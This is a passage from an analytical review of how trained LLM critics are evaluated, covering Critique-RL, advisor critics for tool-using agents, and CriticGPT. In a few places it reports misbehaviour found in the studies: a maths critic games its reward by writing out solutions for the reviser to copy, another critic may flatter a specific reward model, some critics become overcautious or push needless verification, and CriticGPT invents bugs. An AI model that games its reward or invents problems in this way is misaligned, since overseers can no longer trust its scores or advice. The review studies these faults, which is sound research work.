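The critic helped a reviser ten times its size solve only about six more of the 500 problems in MATH-500. With a 7-billion-parameter reviser, the gain on the full MATH test was 12.7 points. The gains differ partly because the larger model leaves fewer errors, and those are harder to fix.

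The last row shows why the first answer is a poor baseline. Critique-RL appears to add 8.75 points, but the imitation critic adds 8.12, so the gain over the imitation critic is 0.6 points. The imitation critic's verdicts on these answers were right only 24.38% of the time. Since 78% of the answers were wrong, it must have failed to flag at least two thirds of the wrong ones. A critic that approves most wrong answers is unlikely to have told the reviser how to fix them, so most of its gain probably came from giving the model a second attempt. Xi and colleagues do not report results for a second attempt without a critique.

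Here too, no larger general model acted as a critic, and the 72-billion model might have gained just as much from its own critiques.

Xi and colleagues also found problems with training a critic only on the corrections it produces. When they rewarded the critic only for a right final answer, it became too cautious and encouraged the reviser to leave answers unchanged. When they gave most of the reward for repairing wrong answers, the critic pushed for changes, and the reviser spoiled more right answers. They fixed this by training the critic on its verdicts first and continuing to reward right verdicts afterwards. A benchmark that reports only final accuracy misses both faults. Reporting the shares of repaired and spoiled answers separately would reveal them.

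### Advice to an agent during a task

A comparison from October 2026 includes a large general model as the critic. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained critics to advise an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine. The critic, which started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, reads everything the agent has done so far and writes an analysis and advice. In training, the critic earned a reward if the agent later succeeded, while the agent stayed unchanged.

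The main test is MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from two to four passages. The agent searches 20 passages supplied with each question and can consult the critic up to three times. The table gives the success rate (%) over 200 questions, with eight attempts at each.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4-billion critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4-billion critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
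| Qwen 3, 4 billion (used in training) | 21.56 | 23.25 | 29.13 | 46.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44 | 34.75 | 36.00 | 41.63 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | 46.63 | 45.31 | 41.13 | 55.94 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56 | 34.44 | 30.19 | 51.00 |

The trained critic beat Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, with all four agents, three of which had played no part in its training. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, its lead of 5.6 points is only 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. Both critics were tested on the same questions, which probably makes the comparison more precise, but Polezhaev and colleagues don't report by how much. The leads of 14.8 and 20.8 points with the last two agents are too large to be due to chance.

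The untrained critic is a good control because it has the same size and instructions as the trained one. It accounts for 6.3 of the 13.2 points that Qwen3-30B-A3B gained, and training accounts for the other 6.9. Kimi K3 did only 1.3 points better than the small untrained critic with this agent. With the last two agents, it did worse than the untrained critic and worse than no advice at all. Kimi K3 is therefore a weak baseline here, like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on CriticEval.

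The prompt may be one reason for Kimi K3's poor results. Each attempt must fit in 8,192 tokens, but the agent is told that it has unlimited actions, and the critic is not told of any limit. A general model that recommends one more check can therefore use up the tokens the agent needs to answer. The trained critic could learn about the limit from thousands of failed attempts.

An example from another test, DeepDive, shows how extra checks can keep an agent from answering. The agent had found the exact title of the paper it was looking for. The untrained critic's advice was to verify a co-author's links to Stanford, and the agent used the rest of its budget on that and never gave a valid title. The trained critic's advice was to return the title. That advice is useful, but deciding when to stop is a different skill from finding an error, and a better prompt might have given Kimi K3 some of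 that skill.

#### Other agents and other tasks

The trained critic's advice was best suited to the agent it had trained with, raising that agent's success rate by 25.3 points and the other three agents' rates by 9.3 to 13.2 points. Polezhaev and colleagues found clearer evidence of this fit when they trained the 4-billion-parameter agent itself on MuSiQue, which raised its success rate to 49.69% without a critic. The existing critic then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. A benchmark that tested a critic only with the agent it had trained with would greatly overstate how much the critic helps other agents.

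The trained agent is also a stronger competitor to the trained critic than Kimi K3 is. With 4 billion parameters and no critic, it scored higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B did with the trained critic (41.63%). Its score is the best indication in the paper of how often the critic could solve the questions itself, since both started from the same model and trained on the same kind of question. A team that can train a small model for one task might do better to train it to perform the task than to critique another model's work. A separate critic is more useful when the team cannot train the agent or wants to use the critic for several tasks.

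MuSiQue is an in-distribution test for this critic, and its advantage was less reliable elsewhere. When the agents had to search Wikipedia, a critic trained for that setting helped Qwen3-30B-A3B reach 20.75%, compared with 20.06% with Kimi K3 and 19.94% with no critic. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried this critic on tasks it had not trained for, web research in DeepDive and customer service for a shop and an airline:

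| Agent and task | No critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion: web research | 26.95 | 27.34 | 34.38 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion: shop | 44.69 | 40.31 | 48.75 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion: airline | 31.25 | 27.50 | 36.88 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion: web research | 48.83 | 41.80 | 49.80 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion: shop | 50.31 | 59.69 | 58.12 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion: airline | 74.38 | 62.50 | 78.12 |

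The trained critic did better than having no critic in all six rows and better than Kimi K3 in five, which is good evidence that it had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. The size of each lead is uncertain because there are only 64 research questions, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, and the paper's error margins cover the variation between repeated attempts but not the choice of tasks.

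#### Maths critics that learn to solve

The method failed on maths when, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions that the reviser could follow. The reward encourages this because a critic whose reviser always copies a correct solution earns the maximum every time, and no advice that leaves the reviser some work can score higher. A critic trained like this could score very well on corrections without being able to say what was wrong with the original answer. The shortcut is harder when the task requires searching for missing facts, because the critic cannot look them up itself, but Polezhaev and colleagues warn that using tools does not rule it out.

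### Which of the earlier confounds remain

Scoring by corrections removes several confounds when a program can check the result. A critic no longer scores higher for sharing GPT-4's mistakes or writing in its style, and its critique isn't compared with a reference. Guessing the verdict raises the score little, because the reviser still has to find the right answer.

Some of these problems recur when a model judges the result. In an experiment with news summaries, Xi and colleagues used Skywork's V2 reward model both to reward their critic in training and to score the revised summaries. The trained critic raised the score by 1.12 points and the untrained version raised it by 0.25, but part of the difference may come from the critic learning to prompt revisions that this particular reward model scores highly.

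The choice of baseline, its prompt, and a test set made like the training data matter as much as before. MuSiQue counts an answer as right only if it matches the key, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. A critic trained on MuSiQue can learn the form of the answers in the key, which a general model cannot know, and pass this on to the agent. Leakage could distort the comparison even more than in a test of verdicts, because a critic that has memorized the result can give it to the reviser. Random errors in the answer key still shrink the gap between two critics' scores.

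Producing an answer, a critique and a revision also takes more computation than producing one answer. Xi and colleagues accounted for this by comparing their method, Critique-RL, with drawing three times as many answers and taking the most common one. Critique-RL still did better on MATH, so extra computation alone does not explain its gains there.

When the reviser is an agent, the timing of the critique can also affect the score. In one of Polezhaev and colleagues' tests, moving a single critique from the third step to the fourth raised the agent's success rate from 17.75% to 30.88%. For a fair comparison, evaluators would choose both the timing and the prompt separately for each critic.

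### Help for human reviewers

People can use the critique too. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.

According to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, trainers created the training data by inserting mistakes into code that ChatGPT had written, then writing feedback as if they had just found them. AIwire (2024) reports that the tests used both inserted bugs and bugs that people had detected. An inserted bug makes scoring easier because the bug that the critique should mention is already known. Annotators agreed far more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on whether it was thorough or petty.

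Inserted bugs are an in-distribution test for this critic, as Feedback Bench is for Prometheus, and favour it over a general model. Natural bugs are a fairer test, though a set of bugs people have already detected leaves out those people tend to miss.

On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Most of that data was not code, so the skill carried over to unfamiliar material. However, the number of errors found does not show how many the model missed.

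The critic also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer into mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* lists fewer petty complaints and fewer invented problems among the trained critic's advantages. It also describes a search procedure that produces longer critiques and can be set to find more real bugs if more invented ones are acceptable. Two critics should therefore be compared at the same rate of invented bugs, since otherwise the more verbose one may look better.

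Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. The people evidently helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. This comparison tests usefulness more directly than a verdict score does, but it measures the quality of the review, not whether anyone repaired the code.

The comparison with human reviewers also cannot separate the effect of critique training from that of scale. As OpenAI's title indicates, the critic was based on GPT-4, and GPT-4 without critique training might have outperformed the reviewers too. To test whether training can replace scale, researchers would need to give the same reviewers some code with critiques from a small trained critic, some with critiques from a large general model, and some with no critique.
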